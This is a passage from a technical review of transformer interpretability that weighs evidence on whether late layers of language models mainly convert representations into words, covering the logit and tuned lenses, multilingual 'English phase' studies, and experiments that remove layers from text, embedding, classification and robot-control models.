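The last row is a control that uses an unrelated word's term. This would restore the usual size of the residual vector, including the few very large entries that Wang and colleagues found to cause much of the harm when layers are cut, but it wouldn't restore the right word. If accuracy still recovered, the problem would have been a mismatch of scale rather than a lost word. It would also help to check whether the damaged model can perform the task with the examples in context, since it might rely on a representation that this method misses.

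None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* gives some reason to think it would work, because a probe fitted on isolated words in Llama-2-7B still reached an AU-ROC of 0.91 on different words inside sentences. At layer 2, a word in context evidently still resembles the same word alone. For the first layer, adding back the words would therefore probably restore most of the task vector. For a layer a quarter or a third of the way up, the Gemma-2 results suggest that recovery would be incomplete, and less complete for capitals than for most tasks.

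## Reading predictions from the middle of the network

Inserting a task vector into another run shows that a middle layer represents the task, but not how close that layer is to the final answer. A more direct method is to convert the layer's residual vector into words and compare them with the model's final output.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the simplest way to do this, the logit lens. It takes the residual vector after layer l, applies the network's final normalisation, multiplies by the unembedding U and converts the scores to probabilities:

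p = softmax( U · norm(x(l)) )

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that this sets the contribution of every later layer to zero, which is the same as deleting those layers without healing.

On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense. The next layers gave guesses with the right part of speech or style, and by the middle of the network the model's final top prediction usually ranked high. When the model had read the "aut" of "autoregressive" in the test passage, the lens first gave "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive".

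The architecture doesn't force middle layers to use a form that the unembedding can read. Nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why they do. First, each layer adds to the stream, so the stream keeps its form unless a layer changes it. Second, weight decay favours spreading a change over many layers. Suppose the size of a layer's output is proportional to its weights, and the penalty is the square of that size. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1, but if ten layers each make a tenth of the change, the total penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Spreading changes over many layers would also help explain why the network still works when any one late layer is removed.

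Some predictions don't form gradually. In a prompt about two meanings of "plasma", GPT-2 correctly repeated the word, but the logit lens ranked it low until the very last layers. Late attention may have fetched the word from earlier in the prompt. Or the vector may have held it all along in a form that the unembedding couldn't read, and only in that case would the last layers be decoding. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations.

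### Fitting a translation for each layer

The logit lens works much worse on some other models. On one passage, its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B were implausible before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. It is also biased, giving some tokens more probability on average than the final layer does. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the lens's average prediction and the final layer's is 4 to 5 bits. The same measure is only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

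One cause is that the missing layers' outputs don't average to zero, so dropping them leaves out a constant that the unembedding expects. Another is that the same feature can point in different directions at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector:

p = softmax( U · norm( A(l) x(l) + b(l) ) )

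Each layer has its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l). Belrose and colleagues start each matrix as the identity and adjust it to minimise the average KL divergence between the full model's distribution and the lens's, without changing the model. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training does not reward the lens for predicting the text better than the model does.

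In models with up to 20 billion weights, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its predictions generally improved smoothly with depth. A map fitted to one layer also worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests whether the lens relies on features the model itself uses by erasing individual directions from the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

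### What a matrix can stand in for

An affine map works on one position at a time, so it can't bring in information from elsewhere in the text. It also applies the same matrix to every input, so it can't perform different operations on different inputs. If it recovers the final prediction from layer 20 of a 32-layer model, a fixed map could have replaced the top 12 layers for that prediction.

This could explain why healing so readily repairs the mismatch at a cut. If the removed layers mostly performed a translation, a short training run should be able to replace it.

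However, a translation doesn't recover everything. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression, fitted on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, to predict GPT-2's last residual vector from each earlier one. From early layers, the top token matched the model's own 28–45% of the time and was among the model's top ten 62–82% of the time. Most of the model's exact choices therefore couldn't be recovered at those depths with a linear map alone.

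Measurements of single layers can make the network look more linear than it is. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how well the best linear map predicts a layer's output from its input, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Scores were close to 0.99 in all the models they tested, but dropped significantly when the researchers subtracted the layer's input from its output and scored only what the layer had added.

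Small updates explain much of the difference. Suppose a layer's contribution is a tenth as long as the stream and no linear map can predict any of it. Its squared length is then about 1% of the total, so the layer still scores 0.99. After 30 layers, thirty such contributions, unrelated to one another, would make up 0.30/1.30, or 23%, of the total squared length. A high score for each layer is therefore better evidence for the weak-update account than for the claim that the late layers together act as a linear converter. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B a few tokens had far larger errors than the rest. A layer could be almost linear on most text and still do something important on those tokens.

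A stronger test is to put a linear map in place of several layers and run the model. *ReplaceMe* does this by changing the output of the last MLP below the cut. If y is the stream just before that MLP adds its output m, the new stream is

y + T m

with the matrix T chosen so that the result resembles what the missing layers would have produced. The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct of removing a quarter of the layers, with no healing.

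| | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.1 | 70% |
| Layers deleted | 2,217 | 58% |
| Layers replaced by a linear map | 15.9 | 63% |

In terms of loss, deletion adds 6.6 and the map removes 4.9 of that, or about three quarters. The map recovers only 5 of the 12 points of lost accuracy. One matrix can therefore repair most of the damage to word prediction, as we would expect if the missing layers mainly converted vectors into a form suited to the output. Part of the benefit may come just from correcting a few badly scaled entries, as in the repair by Wang and colleagues. The map also cannot make up for larger cuts. In another comparison, average accuracy with the map was 64.6% after removing an eighth of the network and 38.6% after removing half.

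A fitted map can also perform computation that the network hasn't done yet. If one entry of the stream holds 3 and another holds 4, a matrix can add them even though the stream doesn't yet contain their sum. Training the map to imitate the model doesn't prevent this, since the model's later layers may also produce 7. A successful tuned lens therefore shows that the remaining computation was simple, but it doesn't show that the stream already contained the answer.

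### English words on the way to Chinese

Translation is a good test of the decoding hypothesis because the same answer can appear in several languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to follow Llama-2 as it produced non-English words. About 90% of the model's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese.

In the main task, the prompt gave four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word, such as the French "fleur", for the model to translate. The other tasks were to repeat a word and to fill in a missing one. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly. They ran similar tests in German, French and Russian.

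On the translation task, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end of the network. The English word led first in all three model sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights). Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases in the 80-layer model.

| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Favoured language | Token energy |
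|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. Complete uncertainty over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would be about 15 bits, so the first half of the network gives almost no sign of the answer. Token energy measures how closely the residual vector lines up with the directions the unembedding reads, relative to a typical token.

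Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because the model learned mostly from English. They prefer this reading to one in which the model translates into English and then into Chinese. Token energy stays low in the middle phase, so much of the vector must hold information that doesn't affect the next-token scores at that depth, such as the context and the target language. In their account, the last layers then express the concept in the target language and discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

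This is close to a direct description of decoding, but it places the language-specific step in the last ten of 80 layers. Gromov and colleagues could remove about 40 layers from this model. They kept the final layer, so at most nine of the removed layers belong to that phase, and the language-specific step can't be what most of them did.

The vocabulary may also partly explain the English phase, which seems to be weaker when a language has its own token for the word. When the task was to repeat a word, Chinese rose alongside English, while in the other languages English still came first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

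The result also depends on the lens. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final output, so at a middle layer it would learn to turn the direction for "flower" into the Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it would hide the English phase they were looking for.

### When the network settles on a language

The output language may already be determined to be Chinese even when the word read at layer 50 is English. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* with activation patching between two runs of Llama-2-7B. One run translated a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and the other translated a word such as "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's residual vector from the first run into the second at a single layer.

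| Layer where they copied the vector | What the second run produced |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

By layer 12 of 32, the vector already determines the output language, several layers before it determines the word. The late layers must therefore produce a word in a language that was set much earlier. A decoder could work this way, since it needs information about which language to produce.

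In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the representation of the word to be translated with an average of its representations across several languages. Translation improved, which supports the idea of shared concepts. If each language had its own incompatible version of the concept, the average should have been unusable.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues that the shared representation is more English than this suggests. The researchers had four larger models write whole sentences and used the logit lens to look for an English equivalent of each word. For Mandarin, they found one for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. English equivalents generally appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. Adding a vector for a topic such as animals also steered the models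 towards that topic more reliably when the vector came from English sentences, even if the output was in another language. That is hard to reconcile with a completely neutral space, although an otherwise neutral space with a bias towards English would fit both sets of results.

The newest evidence separates the signal to write in English from the content of the answer. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's vector from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layer 16 was enough to switch the output to English when the good run's target was English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so at that depth the vector supplied the language but not the content. Content began to transfer at layer 17, and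 the model settled on a particular non-English language only around layer 24. The same order appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at different depths.

If a general preference for English appears before the content, the English phase can't simply be a finished English answer that later gets translated. The results also differ from those of Dumas and colleagues on how early the final language is set, perhaps because one study used single words and the other used whole sentences. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the reverse of their order, so the order may depend on the task.

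Qian and Scherrer also tested four-option reading-comprehension questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the vector from the successful run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16, which is close to chance, and 71% at layer 17. For these questions, most of the information that decides the answer has reached the last position by halfway up the network. This is some of the best evidence for the decoding hypothesis, though the output was only a letter from A to D.

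Other lens studies find the English phase in some settings and not in others. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports one around layer 24 in two 7-billion-weight models, at checkpoints throughout training. In *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), all the languages stay close together through the lower and middle layers, with English generally somewhat ahead. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) finds that when models reason in Japanese, non-English tokens have high probability from the early layers, which suggests that the reasoning isn't just converted into Japanese late in the network. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) finds that models choosing which document to cite don't start by favouring English documents and then switch.

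### Early guesses and late changes

A correct guess at an early layer can be luck. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion weights. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens. The model eventually replaced about 80% of those guesses, but some were bound to be right because these ten tokens make up about a quarter of ordinary text. Many of the matches that Yom Din and colleagues found in early layers were probably lucky in the same way.

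The lens itself might have caused this pattern by learning to favour common words. To check, Gupta and colleagues cut the weight given to "the" by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. The word still dominated the early guesses.

Predictions settle at different depths. In two 32-layer models, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token fact, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Single-token answers emerged around layer 15.

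The first token takes much longer than the other two, which would be odd if late layers only spelled out a finished answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the network has to predict the rest of the answer before it can produce the first token. This prediction would be computation in the late layers, though it could also be part of planning the wording. The gap between single-token and longer answers disappeared when the model recalled a wrong fact, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

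On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top of the tuned lens's predictions in the first half of the network, and the choice between them shifted during the second half. In the reading-comprehension result, the answer transferred from halfway up the network. These findings seem to conflict. They come from different models, but both could be true of the same model, because a vector may contain the answer in a form that later layers use but that a lens fitted to ordinary text doesn't pick up.

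Later layers may still affect the output after the top guess is correct and stable. They might adjust the probabilities, as Csordás and colleagues infer from their own lens curves. In other cases, they can change the answer. When Belrose and colleagues gave three small models prompts containing wrongly labelled examples, accuracy peaked partway up the network and fell to chance by the final layer. The late layers replaced correct answers with wrong ones, so they can't have been only decoding a finished answer.

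This can also happen without misleading examples. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to ordinary benchmark questions and found that, on many tasks, some middle layers gave more accurate answers than the final layer. They suggest that some layers add noise. Another possibility is that the last layers favour whatever text would normally come next, which isn't always the answer the benchmark counts as correct.

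## Cutting off the last layers when the output is not text

The logit lens can read a middle layer only by turning its vector into words, but many systems built on language models don't output text. They sort reviews into good and bad, find the document that best matches a search, or move a robot's arm. Engineers who build these systems usually replace the unembedding with a new output stage trained on the network's vectors.

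If late layers mainly produce words, a system whose output is not text should perform nearly as well without them. Removing them from such a system is a more direct test than deleting a block from a text generator, because no later layer receives an altered input and the new output stage is trained to use the vector it receives. A small drop in performance would not be enough to show that the late layers mainly decode, since the propagation and weak-update accounts also predict one.

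### Dropping the top or the bottom of BERT

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, transformers in which each position can attend to the words on both sides of it. They are trained to fill in hidden words, so they have an output matrix that scores every vocabulary entry, and their last layers could also do decoding. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) removed layers from 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a model that learned to predict words in sequence. They then fine-tuned the shortened models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

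The table shows how the average score over seven tasks changed, in points, when they removed layers from the top.

| Top layers removed | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.3 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 6 | −2.9 | −1.6 | −1.8 |

In every model, removing the same number of layers from the bottom did more harm than any other strategy. The decoding hypothesis predicts this, but error propagation alone could also produce the difference. Removing the top six layers gives an unfamiliar input only to the new classifier, which hasn't been trained yet. Removing the bottom six feeds raw embeddings to layer 7, which passes the resulting errors to the layers above it.

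Removing layers from the middle is a better comparison, and the results differ between models. BERT lost 0.97 points without two middle layers and 1.33 without the top two. With four middle layers removed, it still did about as well as the version cut from the top, so BERT's late layers are no more dispensable than its middle ones. XLNet got much worse without two middle layers, so its late layers do seem more dispensable than its middle ones.

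Sajjad and colleagues also found that removing layers 9 and 11 did less harm than removing layers 11 and 12. If the last layer were the most specialised in producing words, removing it should have done little harm to a classifier. Fine-tuning may explain this result, since it can adapt the last layer to a new task.

The number of top layers that can be removed also depends on the task. If a 1% drop in performance is acceptable, BERT could lose seven layers on the duplicate-question task but only one when judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A layer that only produces words should be useless for both tasks. If so, a model can't have more of these layers than can be removed on the most demanding task, which is one in BERT and four or five in XLNet and RoBERTa.

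### Moving work into the output matrix

None of these cuts changes how much decoding the layers originally had to do. *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) came close to changing that. It compared three trained versions of a 12-layer multilingual encoder that differed only in the output matrix. This matrix holds one vector for each of about 120,000 vocabulary entries, and the vectors were 128, 768 or 3,072 numbers long. The residual stream was 768 numbers wide in every version.

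After training, they discarded the output matrix, which left three networks of identical size. They then fine-tuned these networks on six tasks in many languages. One task, XNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also removed up to four of the last layers and measured performance on XNLI again.

| | 128 | 768 | 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights during training | 115 million | 192 million | 469 million |
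| Weights during fine-tuning | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Hidden words guessed correctly | 59.0% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Average score on the six tasks | 56.6 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| XNLI without the last layer | better | better | worse |
| XNLI without several of the last layers | about the same | much worse | worse |

The last few layers were almost useless for XNLI when the output matrix was smallest, but every layer was useful when it was largest. Chung and colleagues conclude that a larger matrix does some of the word prediction, which keeps the last layers from specialising in it.

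This is compatible with the decoding hypothesis, which predicts that a more capable output stage should make late layers easier to remove when the output is text. If a late layer no longer has to prepare the vector for word prediction, it can do something that other tasks can use, and removing it would then hurt those tasks.

Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages when they tested whether the vector of an English sentence lay closest to that of its German translation. With the smallest matrix, accuracy fell sharply after layer 8. With larger matrices, the two languages stayed close together further up the network, although the last layer was always less language-neutral than the one below it. Wendler and colleagues found a similar shift towards one language near the top of Llama-2.

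The step from 768 to 3,072 is harder to interpret than the step from 128 to 768. Chung and colleagues describe the connection between the stream and the output matrix as a linear projection. If P is that projection, E the output matrix and x the last residual vector, the scores are

E(Px) = (EP)x

and EP is a single matrix that accepts 768 numbers, however long the output vectors are. Unless there is a nonlinear step in between, the widest version can't compute anything that the 768 version couldn't. It may only be easier to train. The narrowest version really is more limited, because it has to squeeze everything it knows about the next word through 128 numbers. So the contrast between 128 and 768 is the cleaner evidence that the output stage and the last layers share a job.

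Another experiment in the same paper counts against the broad decoding hypothesis. Chung and colleagues trained a network with 11 extra layers, 23 in all, instead of a larger output matrix, and then removed the top 11. If the upper half of a network mostly turns finished representations into words, the extra layers should have taken over that work, and the remaining 12 should have performed very well. On XNLI the shortened network did slightly better than the 12-layer one with the 768 matrix (71.2% against 70.4%), but it did clearly worse at finding answers in a passage. On one such test, it got 31.3% of answers exactly right, compared with 37.8% for the 12-layer network. Chung and colleagues suggest that the discarded layers contained useful information about meaning.

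Most experiments on this question remove layers and then infer what those layers did. This one varied how much prediction work the layers had to do, and the last few layers changed accordingly. The models are small encoders that fill in blanks, though, so the numbers may not carry over to an 80-layer text generator.

### Text search with a shortened language model

Text embedding turns a whole text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. A search engine can then compare a query with millions of documents by measuring distances. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) built embedding models from four text-generating models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. They removed the last layers, including the final one, which Gromov and colleagues always kept. They then trained the rest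 for 1,000 steps to bring the vectors of a query and its matching text closer together and move those of other texts away.

The table gives two cuts for each model and the change in its score on a set of embedding tests. The uncut models scored between about 62 and 65.

| Model | Light cut: layers kept | Change | Heavy cut: layers kept | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25 of 32 | −1.5 | 5 of 32 | −6.9 |
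| Mistral-7B | 22 of 32 | −0.1 | 8 of 32 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25 of 28 | +0.3 | 10 of 28 | −3.3 |
| Phi-3 | 25 of 32 | −0.1 | 8 of 32 | −6.3 |

D K and colleagues describe the loss as negligible with up to 30% of the layers removed and modest with up to 80% removed. The claim of negligible loss at 30% fits Mistral best. Llama-3-8B had already lost 1.5 points with 22% removed, and Qwen2-7B dropped distinctly at 30%.

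A Llama model with only five of its 32 layers still produces usable embeddings. This is surprising because Gromov and colleagues found that exam scores in the Llama-2 family fell to chance level when about half the layers were removed. Neither test requires the model to write anything, so the absence of text can't explain the difference. More likely, the exam depends on stored facts, whereas a model can recognise that two texts are about the same thing without knowing much about it.

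It is also hard to find a boundary in these results where a decoder would begin. D K and colleagues found that the final training loss depended more on how many weights remained than on what share of the layers did. Half of Llama-3-8B, with 3.8 billion weights, scored higher than the whole of Phi-3, which is about the same size. If the top third of every network were a decoder, removing it should not hurt any model, and the losses should begin just below it. The pattern looks more like a network gradually running out of capacity.

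A measurement they made before any training does suggest a smaller decoder. They tested how well each layer's unmodified vectors matched queries to texts. In all four models, the matching got worse again starting between 3 and 10 layers from the end, and they used these turning points to choose the light cuts. They suggest that it gets worse because the last layers turn the representation into a probability distribution for the next token, which makes it less suitable for comparing texts.

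### Where the most useful vectors are

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of measurement on 32 embedding tasks, with models that included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of several dozen layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the advantage a little, but probably not by 16%.

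Skean and colleagues tested five image models to find out whether performance peaks at intermediate layers because a model is trained to predict words. In four of them, object recognition improved all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, did best at intermediate layers. It was trained to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. They conclude that next-item prediction causes the peak at intermediate layers.

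This is good evidence that the training objective shapes the last layers, though next-item prediction can't be the only cause. BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, also does better at an intermediate layer. One of the four image models learned to classify labelled pictures, so its last layer was trained for almost the same task that the researchers tested.

Layers above the middle can do more than decode, even when accuracy declines near the top. Gwak and Jung (2025), in *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications*, trained small classifiers on the vectors of five frozen language models. Accuracy generally rose with depth and dipped slightly at the final layer. The best layers they list are about 60% to 80% of the way up, and their gains over the last layer were small. On film reviews, Llama-2-7B scored 95.2% at both layer 20 and layer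 32. Layers nearer the middle were better for judging a review's tone, while later ones were better for sorting news stories by topic.

The dip at the end may come largely from a single sublayer. In *FreeRet*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, as a search engine without further training. They asked it to summarise each input in one word and used the residual vector at the point where it would have written that word as the embedding. They compared vectors from four depths. The scores are the percentage of searches whose top result was correct, averaged over 36 datasets.

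| Where they took the vector | 3B model (36 layers) | 7B model (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| After the final layer | 45.3 | 48.0 |
| Inside the final layer, before its MLP | 50.7 | 53.7 |
| Without the final layer | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Without the last two layers | 50.6 | 48.8 |

Skipping only the last MLP raised both models' scores by more than five points. Cutting further barely helped the smaller model and lowered the larger model's score by nearly five points within two layers.

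Zhu and colleagues also measured how the vector's direction changed over the last five layers. The cosine similarity between one sublayer's output and the next mostly stayed above 0.9, then fell below 0.3 at the final MLP. There the vector suddenly aligned with the unembedding's direction for the word the model was about to write. Men and colleagues had found that this MLP accounts for most of the harm to text when Llama-2-7B loses its final layer. So the same component matters a great deal for text but hinders the model when the output isn't text. The decoding hypothesis predicts this pattern, but here it appears in only one sublayer out of dozens.

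Some tasks without text output still need the upper half of the network. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, froze three language models and trained two small networks to match the vector of an exam question with the vector of the right answer. Guessing gives 25% accuracy. With one phrasing of the input, Granite-4.2-3B reached 47% using the final layer and 37% using the middle layer. With a prompt that asked for a one-word answer, it reached 50% using the final layer and 25% using the middle layer.

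That would fit the late-computation account, since answering a medical question takes more than recognising its topic. Mantha is cautious, however, because the middle-layer runs used a learning rate that later turned out to be too high, each ran only once, and the second may have failed to train. The prompt also matters, because a vector that is about to become a one-word answer already contains a guess at the answer, so the last layers' work on predicting the next word may be just what this task needs.

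### Half a language model in a robot

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot controller that outputs motor commands. It is built on a small model that accepts images and text, but keeps only the first 16 of that model's 32 language-model layers. These layers process camera images, an instruction such as putting a cube in a box, and the positions of the robot's joints. A second transformer, the action expert, reads the resulting vectors and turns random noise into the next 50 movements, using ten steps to do so. Training changes only the action expert and leaves the shortened language model frozen.

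In a simulated set of tasks, the controller succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 86.0% for π0, a controller about seven times its size that uses a complete language model. With a real robot arm, the controller succeeded 78.3% of the time and π0 61.7%. These results show that a robot can follow instructions with the lower half of a language model, even without healing.

The comparison with π0 can't show how much the missing half would have added, because the two controllers differ in size, training data and design. Shukor and colleagues call using half the layers a good trade-off between speed and performance, which suggests that the cut reduced performance somewhat. *MoLe-VLA* (2025) describes a robot controller that decides at each moment which layers to run, and adds a training step to recover information lost by skipping layers.

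The action expert also makes the robot result weaker evidence about the language model. It has about 100 million weights and can draw on all 16 layers, not just the top one, so it may have learned to do some of what the missing layers did.

### When a single layer is enough

In *Why Lift so Heavy?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2024) removed all but the first few of GPT2-XL's 48 layers and fine-tuned what was left to classify short texts by topic, emotion, tone or type of question.

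| Layers kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 48 | 77.0% |
| 24 | 76.7% |
| 12 | 80.1% |
| 2 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 79.5% |

OPT, a 24-layer model, improved from 73.0% to 77.5% when only its first layer remained. GPT2-XL lost little when 47 of its 48 layers were removed, and it is implausible that all 47 only decode. A small loss after a cut therefore doesn't prove that the missing layers only decode.

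In these experiments the model answered by predicting a label word through the ordinary unembedding. Replacing the unembedding with a classifier, so that the output was a category instead of a word, made little difference. With the classifier, one layer scored 79.3% and all 48 scored 76.8%.

The tasks are easy. A film review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and a model can learn that from the words alone, without learning much about how they fit together. The full models also did badly. GPT2-XL with all its layers judged the tone of film reviews correctly only 69% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. Sajjad and colleagues reached 92% with BERT on the same kind of review, but they used the whole training set of 67,000 examples, while Yuan and colleagues used 200. With so few examples, a network of 1.6 billion weights may be harder to fine-tune well than one with a single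 layer, which may be why the shortened models did better.

Both Yuan and colleagues and D K and colleagues always removed layers from the top, without comparing this to a cut of the same size elsewhere. Suppose removing ten layers from the middle of Mistral-7B, followed by the same training, gave embeddings as good as removing the top ten does. Then the task would not need all 32 layers, and the result of removing the top ten would tell us nothing specific about late layers. Hinostroza and colleagues saw something like this when they removed a random quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers.

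One weakness of the control is that a cut in the middle, unlike a cut at the top, leaves a mismatch between the layers on either side. The remaining layers need enough training to repair it, and the experimenter should check that more training no longer helps. The task also has to be hard enough that a one-layer model fails it. Even then, a smaller loss in performance from cutting the top would be consistent with those layers mainly decoding only if the same layers turned out to matter for text.

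## Recognising an answer against producing it after layers are removed

Search engines and robot controllers don't generate text, so removing layers from them can't show how doing so would affect writing. A closer comparison is to ask a model with layers removed the same question with and without answer options. The decoding hypothesis predicts that removing late layers will preserve the model's ability to choose an answer but impair its ability to write one, even when the question is easy.

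### One exam scored three ways

Song and colleagues found such a gap on MMLU when they removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Middle and deep layers mattered when the model had to write its answer, but hardly at all under likelihood scoring. They used two kinds of likelihood scoring, one that compares the listed options and one that scores an answer token by token as a continuation of the text.

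Both kinds gave much the same result. A continuation can be several tokens long, so a longer answer isn't enough to make the late layers matter. The remaining explanations are the two difficulties from the Azores example, competition from the whole vocabulary and mistakes that feed back into the input.

The harm from removing middle layers fits poorly with the hypothesis that the final layers mainly decode. If that hypothesis were right, the gap between a model's ability to recognise an answer and its ability to produce one should appear mainly when late layers are removed.

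In key-value retrieval, the model has to find the value paired with a given key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer barely changed it. The older LLaMA-1 7B also lost some accuracy when layer 8 or layer 10 was removed. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval depends mainly on early layers, but removing the first layer ruins nearly everything a transformer does, not just retrieval. Song and colleagues also scored this test by likelihood, so it doesn't show whether the model could have written the value out.

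MathQA is more informative because it tests mathematics without requiring the model to write out an answer. Removing any single layer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by at most about 6 points, but the losses extended from the early layers into the middle ones. On HellaSwag, which is also multiple-choice, removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference. This weakly suggests that the middle layers do calculation, but it provides no evidence that the late layers do.

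### Where the right option takes the lead

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer a reason why recognition survives large cuts. They apply the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and compute a margin at every layer:

margin = logit of the right option − highest logit among the wrong options

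averaged over questions. The margin is negative in the lower layers, where the model tends to favour one option whatever the question. It turns positive abruptly, at about layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

They then removed layers one by one, each time taking the one with the lowest Block Influence. When they removed only layers above the switch, the right option still took the lead. Once they also removed layers below it, the margin stayed negative through to the output and accuracy collapsed. The later a model switches, the fewer layers can be removed before accuracy collapses, with a correlation of −0.96 across models and tasks.

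In the two Llama models, the choice of option is settled a little past the middle layer, as the decoding hypothesis predicts. In Qwen3-4B, it is settled only after five sixths of the layers, which leaves about six for any decoding. This may also be why the Qwen models collapsed so early when Gromov and colleagues removed layers from them.

The procedure removes the upper layers first. By the time it reaches the lower ones, a Llama model has already lost about 40% of its layers, so the collapse might come from the number of missing layers rather than their position. Shi and colleagues also added random noise to the layers and found the lower ones much more fragile, but error propagation would produce that result too.

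### The last layer of Qwen3-8B

The results differ when the model must write out a solution to a mathematics problem. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3-8B and tested it on GSM8K. The worst removals lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most damaging to remove, whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 35 is the last of 36.

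Song and colleagues removed layer 35's 32 attention heads one at a time to find out what makes the layer so important. Most removals did little or no harm, but a few each lowered the score by about 60 points. They call the heads responsible for these drops "reasoning heads" and conclude that multi-step reasoning depends mainly on a handful of them.

The last layer's position makes that interpretation doubtful. No attention comes after it, so its heads can affect only the choice of the next token. They might perform the last step of a calculation, but they can't store an intermediate result for later use. Removing the last layer also reduced MMLU accuracy comparatively little under likelihood scoring. Both facts are consistent with the layer helping the model generate text.

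But a layer that only decodes a finished answer shouldn't need attention, and Llama-2-7B performed almost as well after Men and colleagues deleted its last attention sublayer. The attention heads in Qwen3-8B may be copying numbers or names from the problem into the solution, which is neither reasoning nor decoding a finished answer.

Song and colleagues removed the "reasoning heads" only on GSM8K. A simple control would be to remove the same heads while the model writes a summary. If the summary failed too, "reasoning heads" would be the wrong name for them.

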